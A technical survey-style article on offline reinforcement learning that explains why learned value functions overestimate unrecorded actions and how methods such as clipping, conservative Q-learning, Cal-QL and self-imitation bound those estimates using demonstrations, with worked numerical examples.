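# Bounding learned value functions with demonstrations in offline reinforcement learning

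## Learning values from recorded behaviour, and why the estimates run too high

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try anything out during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* (Kumar, 2023) lists robotics, healthcare, power grids and autonomous driving among the fields where learning by trial and error is too expensive or dangerous. Most offline methods learn a function that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. That function tends to overrate actions and situations missing from the record, and a system that acts on the inflated estimates can do far worse than whoever produced the record. Some methods address this by keeping the estimates within limits derived from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or system performing the task acceptably.

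### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s (for example, a robot's joint angles and velocities), takes an action a, receives a number r called the reward, and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may be random, so it assigns each state a probability distribution over actions.

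The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards.

Suppose a demonstration passes through three states, s1, s2 and s3, and then ends. Every step earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The action in s3 earns 1 and nothing follows, so its Q-value is 1. The action in s2 earns 1, with another 1 to come a step later, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The Q-value of the action in s1 is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71.

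This backward calculation is the Bellman backup. For a given policy it reads

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected Q-value at s′ of the action the policy takes there).

Q-learning, the best-known method built on the Bellman equation, replaces the value of the policy's own next action with the largest Q-value available at s′. The solution then gives the Q-values of the best possible policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state. With a small table of states and actions, repeating the backup converges on the right values. Realistic problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network, called the critic, estimates the Q-values. Training moves the critic's output for (s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The second term of this target is calculated from the critic's own current estimates, which is called bootstrapping.

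When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, a program cannot check every action to find the one with the highest value. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the critic assigns high values. This does little to reduce overestimation, since training still moves the actor towards whichever actions the critic values most highly.

### Demonstrations, logged data and what lies outside them

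An offline dataset is a collection of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The policy that produced them, called the behaviour policy, is usually unknown. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) allows historical data from any combination of manual operation and supervisory control.

Logged data of this kind can be of any quality. Demonstrations may have the same file format, but someone vouches for their quality. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, distinguish methods by what they assume about the data. Imitation learning copies recorded behaviour and needs that behaviour to be good, whereas offline reinforcement learning (they use the older name, batch reinforcement learning) places no restriction on the quality of the data. If the three-step trajectory is a demonstration, 2.71 is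 a return that an acceptable performance achieved from s1. If it comes from the log of a faulty controller, 2.71 is still the return that was obtained, but it is not evidence of what a competent performance would achieve. Any method that takes its limits from demonstrations therefore relies on the assumption that the demonstrated behaviour was good.

The support of the data is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that the behaviour policy visits with non-zero probability. Anything outside the support is out-of-distribution, but the term is ambiguous unless it specifies a state or an action. An untried action in s2 is an out-of-distribution action in a state that the data covers. If that action leads to a state the demonstrator never visited, the system is in an out-of-distribution state, for which the data contains no recorded actions.

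Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states cause trouble at different times. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary offline training never evaluates the critic at an out-of-distribution state, because every next state s′ in a target comes from the dataset. It does evaluate unfamiliar actions at the dataset's states. Some methods generate next states with a learned model of the environment, so they can evaluate the critic at unfamiliar states during training too. Unfamiliar states also appear after deployment, when the policy's choices lead the system away from the recorded trajectories. Most of the literature has concentrated on actions, though *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes a line of work on distribution shift in both.

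### Why the maximum picks out the errors

Suppose a state offers m actions that are all equally good, and the critic's estimates are off by independent random amounts, each uniform between −1 and 1. The average error is zero, but the largest of the m estimates is the one with the highest error, and it exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives this formula along with a more general theorem, which does not require independent errors and shows that errors from any source can push the maximum upwards even when the estimates are right on average. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) had already identified systematic overestimation as a prime source of failure when Q-learning uses an approximating function instead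 of a table.

Offline data worsen the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum over actions. For recorded actions, training repeatedly moves the estimate towards a target that contains a real reward. Estimates for unrecorded actions get no such correction and depend on how the network extrapolates, so their errors are likely to be larger in both directions. Large underestimates don't affect the maximum, but large overestimates raise it.

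Now suppose the critic assigns a value of 5 to an untried action in s2. The recorded action in s2 keeps its correct value of 1.9, since its target depends only on s3. But the target for s1 uses the highest value in s2, which is now 5, so it becomes 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

| State and action | Value from the demonstration | Value once the untried action stands at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| s3, recorded action | 1 | 1 |
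| s2, recorded action | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| s2, untried action | none | 5 |
| s1, recorded action | 2.71 | 5.5 |

The error has spread from an action nobody took to one the demonstrator did take, in a state the data cover well. It would also spread to a state before s1, giving a target of 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95 where the demonstration supports 3.44. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation as the gap between the critic's value and what the policy that trusts the critic would actually earn. By that measure, the overestimate can be larger than the table suggests. If the untried action ends the task with no reward, the policy that picks it earns 1 from s1, while the critic predicts 5.5 and the demonstrator earned 2.71.

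The untried action may also really be worth 5. Nothing in the three recorded steps rules that out, so the learner cannot distinguish a true discovery from a network artefact.

### Why the errors accumulate and nothing removes them

Each step back multiplies the inherited error by γ, so in the example it shrinks from 3.1 at s2 (5 against 1.9) to 2.79 at s1. On its own that would fade. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, show why it need not. Write ζₖ for the critic's total error after k rounds of training and δₖ for the fresh error made in round k, that is, the distance between the critic and the target it was meant to match. Then

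ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max over a′ of the expected ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′).

Every round discounts the old error and adds a new one. Even if the new error never exceeds some amount D, the total can still reach D/(1 − γ), which is ten times D when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times D when γ is 0.99. There is no good reason to expect D to be small for unrecorded actions, because training never directly reduces the error there. A neural network can also feed errors back into its own targets, because its parameters are shared across all inputs. An update that raises the estimate for s1 towards 5.5 may also raise the estimate for the untried action in s2 above 5, and the next round of targets is then computed from that higher estimate.

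In online reinforcement learning, this process largely corrects itself. An agent that overrates an action tries it, receives a lower reward than expected, and trains on the result. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that the overestimation can even help, because it leads the agent to explore what it knows little about. Offline, the agent can't add that corrective transition to the dataset, so the estimate of 5 stays and the policy keeps moving towards the overrated action.

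Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In their most informative experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm and learned from the same stored transitions, but only one had chosen the actions. The other agent did markedly worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million transitions recorded from a trained expert, which covered only a narrow range of actions. Even with expert data, the agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

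A larger dataset does not fix this either. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, on expert data for a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative while the critic's estimates were very large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. This error is therefore distinct from plain overfitting, which more data should reduce. Overfitting also occurs. In small test problems where he could compute exact answers, Kumar found that stopping training at the right moment improved Q-learning. Untried actions are thus not the only source of error, though the methods below mainly target them.

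The standard fixes from online learning are also not enough. Double Q-learning keeps two value estimates, selects the action with one and evaluates it with the other, so that an overestimate in the first does not pass straight into the target. This works to the extent that their errors are independent. Offline, both estimates are learned from the same transitions, which do not include the untried action in s2. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, double Q-learning and target networks, which are slowly updated copies of the critic, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

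### Costs as a separate quantity

Many safety requirements fit badly into a single reward. If a designer subtracts points for collisions, a policy that collides can still score best by gaining enough reward elsewhere. A constrained Markov decision process represents the safety requirement separately from the reward. It adds a cost c(s, a), which counts violations of the requirement, and a budget d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted sum of costs is at most d.

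A learner can train a second critic for cost in the same way as the first, but the selection effect then works in the opposite direction, because a policy trained to keep cost low selects actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Learning a cost critic is harder when the demonstrators are careful, since their recordings may contain no violations and every recorded cost is then zero. Often the data has no cost signal, and the constraint itself has to be inferred from the demonstrations, a problem known as constraint learning. In the running example, an untried action in s2 could truly bring a return of 5 and still break a safety requirement, and even a perfectly accurate Q-value for reward would not show the violation.

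### Three kinds of response, and where they stand

Some methods restrict the policy to actions that are close to the recorded ones or reasonably likely under the behaviour policy. Others, such as conservative Q-learning, penalise the values by adding a training term that lowers the critic's estimates for unrecorded actions. A smaller group bounds the values explicitly. For example, *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets the critic estimate the value of an unrecorded action freely, then caps the estimate at the value of the best recorded action in that state.

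Papers do not always classify a method the same way. Liu and colleagues count implicit Q-learning (IQL), a popular method whose targets use only recorded actions, as value regularisation. *SMAC* (2026) cites it among methods that train the policy to stay near the data, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* places it with methods that recast the problem as supervised learning.

Keeping a policy too close to the recorded actions lowers its performance, and so does letting it stray too far. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) measured both effects for TD3+BC, a simple method that penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, by varying the strength of the penalty on nine simulated locomotion tasks from D4RL, the usual benchmark. With a fairly strong penalty, the mean score was 66.6. It fell to 41.9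 over a middle range of weaker penalties and to 19.3 over the weakest range. Too strong a penalty did much less harm on these tasks, with a score of 62.6 at a very strong setting.

The same experiments hint at where the damage arises. Choi and colleagues also trained chains of four actors, each tied to the one before. Only the first, which stayed closest to the data, supplied actions for the critic's targets, and only the last was deployed. These chains averaged 79.9 in the middle range, even though in a follow-up comparison the deployed policy had moved further from the recorded actions than TD3+BC's. This fits the account above, in which the harm comes mainly from untried actions entering the targets, but does not prove it, because the comparison measured distances between actions and not the critic's accuracy.

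Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, re-ran ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets under one protocol and found none that did well on all of them. The strongest were ReBRAC, a descendant of TD3+BC, which came top on five datasets for at least some tuning budgets, and IQL, which did so on four. They also found that many published methods owe part of their scores to extensive and often unreported tuning, in which researchers run candidate policies in the real test environment and keep the settings that work. Such tuning gives the methods the corrective experience that the offline setting is supposed to exclude. This makes published scores hard to compare, and they probably overstate what a method would achieve for someone who has only the recorded data.

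## What a demonstrated return can and cannot bound

Methods that explicitly bound the critic's values need a number to use as the bound. Demonstrations supply returns, such as the 2.71 obtained from s1, but working out what such a return establishes takes some care.

"Bound" has two meanings here. It can be a claim about the true value, for example that the best possible return from s1 is at least 2.71. This claim rests on assumptions about the task, and its truth doesn't depend on the critic's outputs. "Bound" can also mean a limit that a designer places on the critic's estimates during training, such as a cap of 1.9 on the untried action in s2. Such a limit can make the resulting policy better or worse, but it isn't a claim that can be true or false.

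An imposed limit is sometimes also a true bound. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a variant of Q-learning that penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy. It proves that training still converges to the optimal values when every update is clipped between true lower and upper bounds on those values. A limit that is not a true bound has no such guarantee. If the untried action in s2 is worth 5, a limit of 1.9 keeps the critic wrong however long it trains.

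A bound on the true value may also hold only with some probability. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) defines a value for each confidence level as the largest q such that the optimal value Q*(s, a) is at least q with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is over the random collection of the dataset. With δ = 0.05, q exceeds the true value for at most one dataset in twenty.

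### Direction, scope and strength

An upper limit keeps a value estimate from rising too high, while a lower limit keeps it from falling too low. Preventing overestimation requires upper limits, but demonstrations give firmer support to lower ones.

The limits also differ in scope. A single number, such as the highest return in the data, can apply to every state. A limit can also be specific to one state, like the cap that Liu and colleagues place on unrecorded actions. A state missing from the data can take its limit from the most similar demonstrated state.

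How strictly a limit holds depends on how training enforces it. Suppose the target for the untried action in s2 is 5 and the limit is 1.9. Hard clipping replaces the target with 1.9. A softer method keeps the target at 5 and adds a penalty to the training loss when the critic's estimate, Q, exceeds 1.9. Above that limit, the critic minimises (Q − 5)² + λ(Q − 1.9)², so it settles at (5 + 1.9λ)/(1 + λ). This is 3.45 when λ is 1 and 2.18 when λ is 10, and it stays above 1.9 for any finite λ.

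A limit on the average over actions is weaker still. If s2 had two untried actions with estimates of 5 and −2, their average of 1.5 would satisfy a limit of 1.9, but the maximum would still be 5. Weighting the average by how often the policy takes each action reduces this problem, because a policy that takes the action rated 5 more often also raises the average. The guarantees for such methods are also weaker. Hong and colleagues prove for the penalty-based version of their method that the estimated value of a state stays below the optimal value with the chosen probability, but the estimate for an individual action may still be too high.

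### Why a demonstrated return is a lower bound

The argument requires a deterministic world, in which the same action in the same state always brings the same reward and next state, and a system that can take every action the demonstrator took. The system could then repeat the demonstration from s1 and collect 2.71 again. The optimal value of s1 is by definition the highest return any policy can reach from there, so it is at least 2.71. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) uses the same inequality in a proof. In a deterministic task, the return of any episode is at most the optimal value of the state where it starts.

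Several demonstrations together can give a tighter lower bound than any one of them alone. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (Hoppe and Toussaint, 2020) treats stored transitions as a graph, with states as nodes and recorded actions as edges. It computes exact Q-values on this graph, as though the recorded actions were the only ones available. The real task allows other actions too, and having more choices cannot reduce the optimal value, so the graph's values are lower bounds on the optimal ones. Suppose a second demonstration passes through s2, takes a different action and collects a return of 3 from there. The bound for s1 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, although no recorded trajectory from s1 earned that much. The trajectories must share exactly the same state, to the precision of the stored numbers, which limits how often this helps with continuous quantities such as joint angles.

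The recording must also run to the end of the task. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the recording stops after three steps, the recorded return of −2.71 leaves out the later negative rewards, so the optimal value may be lower than −2.71. Hoppe and Toussaint leave such loose ends out of their graph.

The bound applies to the optimal value, but an actor-critic method usually estimates the value of the policy it is training. If that policy takes the untried action in s2 and receives no reward, its return from s1 is only 1. A critic held at 2.71 or above would then overestimate the current policy's value, even though the bound is correct for the optimal policy.

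### Why it is not an upper bound

A demonstrated return is an upper bound on the optimal value only if the demonstrator acted optimally. Assuming this is much stronger than assuming the demonstration was acceptable. If the untried action in s2 is worth 5, for example, the optimal value at s1 is 5.5, about twice what the demonstrator obtained.

El Shar and Jiang (2020), in *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning*, construct a true upper bound by imagining a planner who sees the outcome of every chance event before choosing. The planner can always ignore this information, so its average return is at least the optimal value. Suppose a safe action returns 1.5 and a gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Without foresight, the safe action is best, since the gamble averages only 1. The planner gambles only when the gamble will win, and averages 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35. This is a valid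 but loose upper bound on the optimal value of 1.5, and El Shar and Jiang tighten it by penalizing the planner for using the information. The calculation requires a known rule for how each action, combined with each chance event, changes the state. Demonstrations do not provide that information for untried actions.

Adamczyk and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds from any estimate of the values, however poor, but here too the missing actions matter. Without the penalty for departing from a reference policy, their upper bound is

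Q*(s, a) ≤ r + γ(V(s′) + max Δ/(1 − γ)),

where V(s′) is the highest estimated value at the next state and Δ is the gap between a target and the current estimate. For the lower bound, the smallest Δ replaces the largest. Both extremes have to be taken over every state and action. In their experiments with neural networks, Adamczyk and colleagues take them over a batch of stored transitions instead, and justify this with assumptions about smoothness and the number of samples.

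The substitution fails on the three-state record. Once the critic has learned the false value of 5, its estimates match its targets at all three recorded actions, so every Δ is zero. The formula then gives 5.5 as both the upper and lower bound for s1, even if the untried action is worthless and the true optimum is 2.71. Bounds computed from the critic's own estimates can therefore fail to reveal errors in those estimates.

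An upper limit taken from demonstrations is therefore a cautious choice, and whether it helps depends on how likely the untried action is to be better. Suppose the untried action is worth 5 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The recorded action is worth 1.9, so avoiding the untried one gives a higher expected return whenever p is below 1.9/5, or 0.38. The critic's high estimate is weak evidence that p is large, because taking a maximum tends to select overestimates. But if the demonstrator was known to be mediocre, better actions would be more plausible, and the limit would be more likely to reduce the return.

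### When the demonstrator was lucky

Chance also undermines the lower bound. Suppose the demonstrator took the gamble and won, so the recorded return is 10 even though the expected value is 1. Nobody can reliably repeat that return. Using it as a lower bound forces the critic to overestimate the gamble's value tenfold, and it is too high to rule out most errors as an upper bound.

*Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh et al., 2018) therefore assumes a deterministic environment when it claims that a single recorded return is a lower bound on the optimal value. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (Tang, 2020) shows that in stochastic environments, the expected return of any behaviour policy is still a lower bound, because the optimal policy does at least as well on average. For the gamble, that bound is 1. But recordings contain individual outcomes, and Tang warns that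 substituting one sampled return for the expectation introduces bias, especially when returns vary a lot.

Penalising the critic only for falling below recorded returns biases its estimate upward. A win of 10 pulls the estimate up, but a loss of 0 adds no penalty because it lies below the estimate. If this one-sided penalty and the ordinary squared error have equal weight, an estimate trained on many plays of the gamble settles at 1.82 instead of the mean return of 1, and collecting more plays does not remove the excess.

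Using the best return in the dataset as the limit makes the problem worse. If twenty demonstrators take the gamble, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them wins, so a larger dataset is more likely to give an inflated limit. The average return is more reliable, with a standard error of 0.3 around the true value of 1 over a hundred plays, but only if the dataset includes the losing plays. If someone has kept only the successful runs, as is natural when selecting demonstrations, the average is also 10.

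Hoppe and Toussaint offer a partial repair. If repeating the same actions from the same state never changes the return by more than δ (an amount of return, not a probability), the lower bound still holds after subtracting δ. For the gamble, δ is 10 and the bound drops to zero, which was already known without a demonstration. The repair is more useful when chance causes only small disturbances. Hoppe and Toussaint added random noise to each movement in a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole. Every algorithm did worse as the noise grew, but theirs kept its advantage over the standard one. This noise only pushes the peg slightly off course, so the experiment is a weak test of how the method handles rare, large wins.

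### One limit for the whole dataset

The simplest upper limit uses only the range of rewards. If no reward exceeds a positive r_max, no discounted return exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), even in a stochastic environment. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 10. The best return in the data, 2.71, is a tighter choice. The table compares both with a limit set for s2 alone, when the critic assigns 5 to the untried action there.

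| Upper limit applied in s2 | Untried action | Recorded action | Resulting target for s1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Reward range: 10 | 5 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Best return in the data: 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.9 | 3.44 |
| Best recorded value in s2: 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.71 |

The limit of 10 changes nothing in this example, though it would stop an estimate from growing indefinitely. The limit of 2.71 removes most of the false value, but the untried action still ranks above the recorded one, so the policy still picks it. This limit is too high for s2 because the demonstrator earned 2.71 over three steps, and only two steps remain at s2. A single limit for all states has to be high enough for the state with the most reward ahead of it, which makes it too high for the others. A limit of 1.9 at s2 removes the preference for the untried action and restores the correct target for s1. But it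 leaves the two actions tied, so the policy would need a small extra margin to favour the recorded one.

### What clipping has achieved in practice

Theoretical work routinely uses the range of possible returns to bound value estimates. For example, the offline algorithm in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) clips its value estimates to the interval [0, H], where H is the length of the task.

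Such wide limits seem to help little when the agent can still explore. On the peg task, Hoppe and Toussaint found no significant effect from limits based on the known reward range. When they used the lowest and highest rewards observed so far instead, performance got worse. Rewards in that task run from −1 to 0 at the goal, so an agent that has not yet come near the goal would set its upper limit too low. Hoppe and Toussaint suggest that upper limits matter less than lower ones because an agent tends to visit the states it overrates. An offline learner cannot visit those states to correct its estimates, so upper limits probably matter more offline than they did in this experiment.

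In online tests in simulated mazes, Adamczyk and colleagues found that limits specific to each state and action sped up learning more than the constant reward-range limits did. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) also applied limits derived from the learner's own networks to Mountain-Car, a standard online test in which a weak car must climb a hill. Violations of the limits shrank during training while rewards improved. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because networks can become self-consistent without becoming accurate.

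The most direct offline evidence comes from Kim and Sycara (2025), in *B3C*, who studied teams of agents that share one critic. The critic has to judge combinations of actions, and with more agents a larger share of the possible combinations is missing from the data. Their method combines an imitation penalty like that of TD3+BC with a clipped target,

r + γ min(Q(s′, a′), R*),

where R* is the highest total reward of any recorded episode, multiplied by an adjustable factor M that they nearly always set to 1. Without clipping, the targets sometimes diverged and performance fell at the same time. The divergence came faster in a pursuit game with nine agents than with three. Clipping prevented it or brought it under control quickly, which allowed the policy to follow the critic more and imitate the data less.

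The gains from clipping were uneven. On expert data for a simulated running robot with six agents, clipping raised the score from 1,043 to 5,404. On expert data for a hopping robot, with a simpler critic, it lowered the score from 3,598 to 1,549. On one mixed dataset the clipped method scored 1,103, less than half the dataset's average of 2,486. In three simpler games, most of the improvement over earlier results came from tuning. On random data from one of them, the imitation method's published score was 9.8. Retuning raised it to 72.6, and clipping added only 0.7.

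Some of the trained policies earned far more than the supposed maximum. On medium-quality data for the running robot, the best recorded episode scored 2,114 and the learned policy scored 4,757. Kim and Sycara explain that clipping limits the estimates used in training but does not cap what the policy can achieve. The limit is also loose, because R* is an undiscounted sum of rewards, while the critic estimates returns discounted with γ = 0.99. Over an episode of 1,000 equal rewards, the undiscounted sum is about ten times the discounted one, so the limit leaves ample room for a policy twice as good as the best demonstration.

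Setting M to 1/10 would bring the limit close to the best discounted return under the same assumptions. In Kim and Sycara's comparison, this tighter limit did better than no clipping, but M = 1 did better than M = 1/10 on every dataset except the mixed one where the method had fallen far below the average. On that dataset, lowering the limit improved the score.

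## Lower limits from pessimistic estimation and from the demonstrator's own return

Kumar and colleagues introduced Conservative Q-learning (CQL) in 2020. During training, it pushes down the values of actions the policy favours, rather than clipping only the targets above a chosen number. This makes the critic's estimate for the policy a lower bound on the policy's true value. But nothing in CQL stops the estimate from falling far below every return in the data, so some later methods use the demonstrator's own return as a lower limit.

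### How CQL lowers its estimates

At the states in the dataset, CQL minimises

α × (push-down − push-up) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y)².

The squared term is the usual error between the estimate and its target y. The push-down term is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from a distribution μ, normally one close to the current policy, and the push-up term is the average over recorded actions. Minimising the loss lowers the estimates for the policy's actions and raises the estimates for recorded actions, and the weight α controls how strongly.

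Suppose ten demonstrations pass through s2. Nine take the familiar action worth 1.9, and one takes a rarer action that really is worth 5. The policy in training takes the rare action 90% of the time. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = y − α(μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

where β(a|s) is the fraction of demonstrations that take the action. Without the push-up term, the −1 disappears. The table shows the results for α = 0.5, with μ equal to the policy and both targets correct.

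| | True value | Push-down only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare action | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Common action | 1.9 | 1.84 | 2.34 |
| Average over the policy's actions | 4.69 | 0.63 | 1.13 |

Pushing down alone puts both estimates below the true values. Adding the push-up term lifts the common action above its true value, but the average over the policy's actions is still well below 4.69. Kumar and colleagues prove that with the push-down term alone and a large enough α, the bound is pointwise, meaning that with high probability, no action at any state in the data has an estimate above its true value. They also prove that with both terms, the bound holds only for the average over the policy's actions in each state. This guarantee is weaker, but it covers the quantity that policy training uses, and the estimates are less pessimistic.

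How large α must be depends on the error that comes from having a finite dataset. With exact rewards and transition probabilities, any positive α is enough. Otherwise, for the version with both terms, the required α grows with the largest possible reward and with 1/(1 − γ), and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state. It is also inversely proportional to the sum over actions of

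π(a|s)(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

which is zero for a policy that matches the data and positive for any other. The sum is 7.11 for the policy in the example and 0.11 for one that takes the rare action 20% of the time. Other things being equal, the second policy needs an α 64 times as large, because the penalty almost vanishes near the data while the sampling error remains. The condition also contains a constant that depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are, which the designer does not know. In practice, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically for continuous control and fixed it by hand for Atari games.

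Both theorems assume that every action was recorded at least once at each state in the data. An unrecorded action has no squared term to balance the push-down, so its entry in a table would fall without limit. The main version of CQL reduces this problem by replacing the push-down average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the maximum. The push then weakens as an action's estimate drops, but never reaches zero.

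With neural networks, the bounds held in the cases Kumar and colleagues checked. On three datasets for the simulated hopping robot, CQL predicted returns between 7 and 43 below what its policies earned. Without the push-up term, its predictions were between 23 and 157 too low. A common alternative, which takes the lowest estimate from twenty critics, gave predictions at least 2,470 too high. CQL also improved the policies, mostly on mixed data. On a mixture of random and expert behaviour for a simulated walking robot, it scored 91.1, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 2.7.

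### When a lower bound is too low to be useful

An estimate of −100 for every action in the running example would be a valid lower bound, but it would give almost no information about how well any policy performs. CQL can also change which action the policy chooses, because it lowers the actions' estimates by different amounts. In the example, it ranks the common action above the better, rarer one whenever α exceeds about 0.35.

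Hong and colleagues saw a similar failure in a small grid world with lava. At high penalty weights, CQL followed a longer route that was common in the data instead of the best one. They reduced the chance of slipping from 30% in the training data to 15% at evaluation, which favoured methods that could become less cautious.

On standard locomotion tasks with three simulated robots, Liu and colleagues showed that CQL's average estimates lay well below the highest returns in the datasets. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since even an accurate average over states and actions would fall below the best return. But *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared CQL's estimates with true values on a robotic pick-and-place task and also found the estimates much too low.

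Nakamoto and colleagues studied online fine-tuning, in which a policy trained offline continues training in the real environment. Suppose CQL estimates the value of the demonstrated action in s1 at −10, although its true value is 2.71. The agent tries a poor action, earns 0.5, and training raises that action's estimate towards 0.5. This estimate is now much higher than the demonstrated action's, so the policy switches to the poor action. In the pick-and-place task, CQL's success rate dropped at the start of fine-tuning and recovered only as its estimates rose to the scale of the true values.

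### Stopping the push at the demonstrator's return

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) changes only the push-down term. It replaces Q(s, a) there with

max(Q(s, a), V_β(s)),

where V_β(s) is the value of the behaviour policy in that state. While an action's estimate is above V_β(s), the loss pushes it down as before. Once the estimate falls below V_β(s), the maximum is a constant and the push-down stops. Nakamoto and colleagues call the critic calibrated if the average estimate over the policy's actions is at least V_β(s) in every state of the dataset.

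In the ten-demonstration example, V_β(s2) is 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.21. The rare action's estimate now settles at 2.21 instead of 1, and the common action's stays at 2.34. The average over the policy's actions is 2.22, which is above the demonstrators' average and below the policy's true value of 4.69. The lower limit has corrected the scale of the estimates, but they still rank the common action above the rare one, which is better.

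Estimates can also fall below V_β, because low targets and the network's shared parameters can still lower them after the push-down stops there. Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the limit for every state and action, but report that it holds well enough on average.

They explain the benefit by splitting the shortfall from optimal performance into two parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − max Q) + (max Q − V^π).

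Here V* is the optimal value of the starting state and V^π is the value of the current policy. Excessive pessimism enlarges the first part, and overestimation enlarges the second. Calibration limits the first part to at most V* − V_β, so the demonstrator's return is most useful as a lower limit when the demonstrator was close to optimal.

The experiments covered eleven tasks, including maze navigation by a simulated four-legged robot, kitchen chores by a robot arm, and manipulation by a simulated hand. For the hand tasks, the data were 25 human demonstrations plus trajectories from a policy trained by imitation. The table gives average scores out of 100 and cumulative regret, the average shortfall during fine-tuning on a scale where 1 is worst.

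| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Before fine-tuning, Cal-QL was barely better than CQL. This fits the example above, where correcting the scale does little for a policy that never receives new data. The gains came during fine-tuning and varied widely between tasks. When the simulated hand had to reposition a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. On the two medium-sized mazes, both methods finished at 97 or 98.

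Nakamoto and colleagues traced this difference to how varied the data was. They built a maze dataset in which a scripted controller always travelled between the same two points. On this narrow dataset, CQL's estimates were far too low and its performance dropped without recovering, whereas Cal-QL avoided the drop. On a varied maze dataset, the limit almost never took effect, so the two methods behaved alike. Demonstrations are usually narrow, so they are the kind of data where this limit is most likely to help.

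### Raising estimates to a recorded return

Self-imitation learning actively raises estimates. Oh and colleagues designed it for an online agent that learns from its own best past episodes. For a recorded state, action and return R, it adds two losses:

- value loss: ½ (max(R − V(s), 0))²
- policy loss: −log π(a|s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the state. If V(s1) is 1 and a recorded return from s1 is 2.71, the value loss raises the estimate towards 2.71 and the policy loss makes the recorded action more likely, with a weight of 1.71. If V(s1) is 5, both losses are zero. The method therefore does not correct overestimation, and an offline learner would need to combine it with an upper limit or penalty.

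Oh and colleagues link the losses to a version of Q-learning that raises an estimate only when it lies below a recorded return. They argue that this is justified because an agent can repeat a recorded success in a deterministic world. Adding the losses to A2C, a standard online actor-critic algorithm, raised the median score on 49 Atari games from 96.1% of human performance to 138.7% and improved scores on 35 of the games. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the agent scored 2,500, while three methods that reward agents for visiting unfamiliar states scored at most 273.

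The limit depends on the agent having succeeded at least once. In another game, Venture, the agent never received a reward, so it had nothing to imitate. Mediocre successes can also hold the agent back. In a small test world, two nearby apples gave minor rewards and a locked-away treasure gave a large one. With self-imitation alone, the agent settled on collecting the apples. It reliably reached the treasure only when self-imitation was combined with an exploration bonus.

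*Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) extends the idea by applying the losses to demonstrations. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists other variants, including Tang's generalisation and a method that adapts self-imitation to value-based algorithms. Tang's lower bound uses n recorded steps followed by an estimate of the remaining return, which trades off bias in the final values against speed of convergence.

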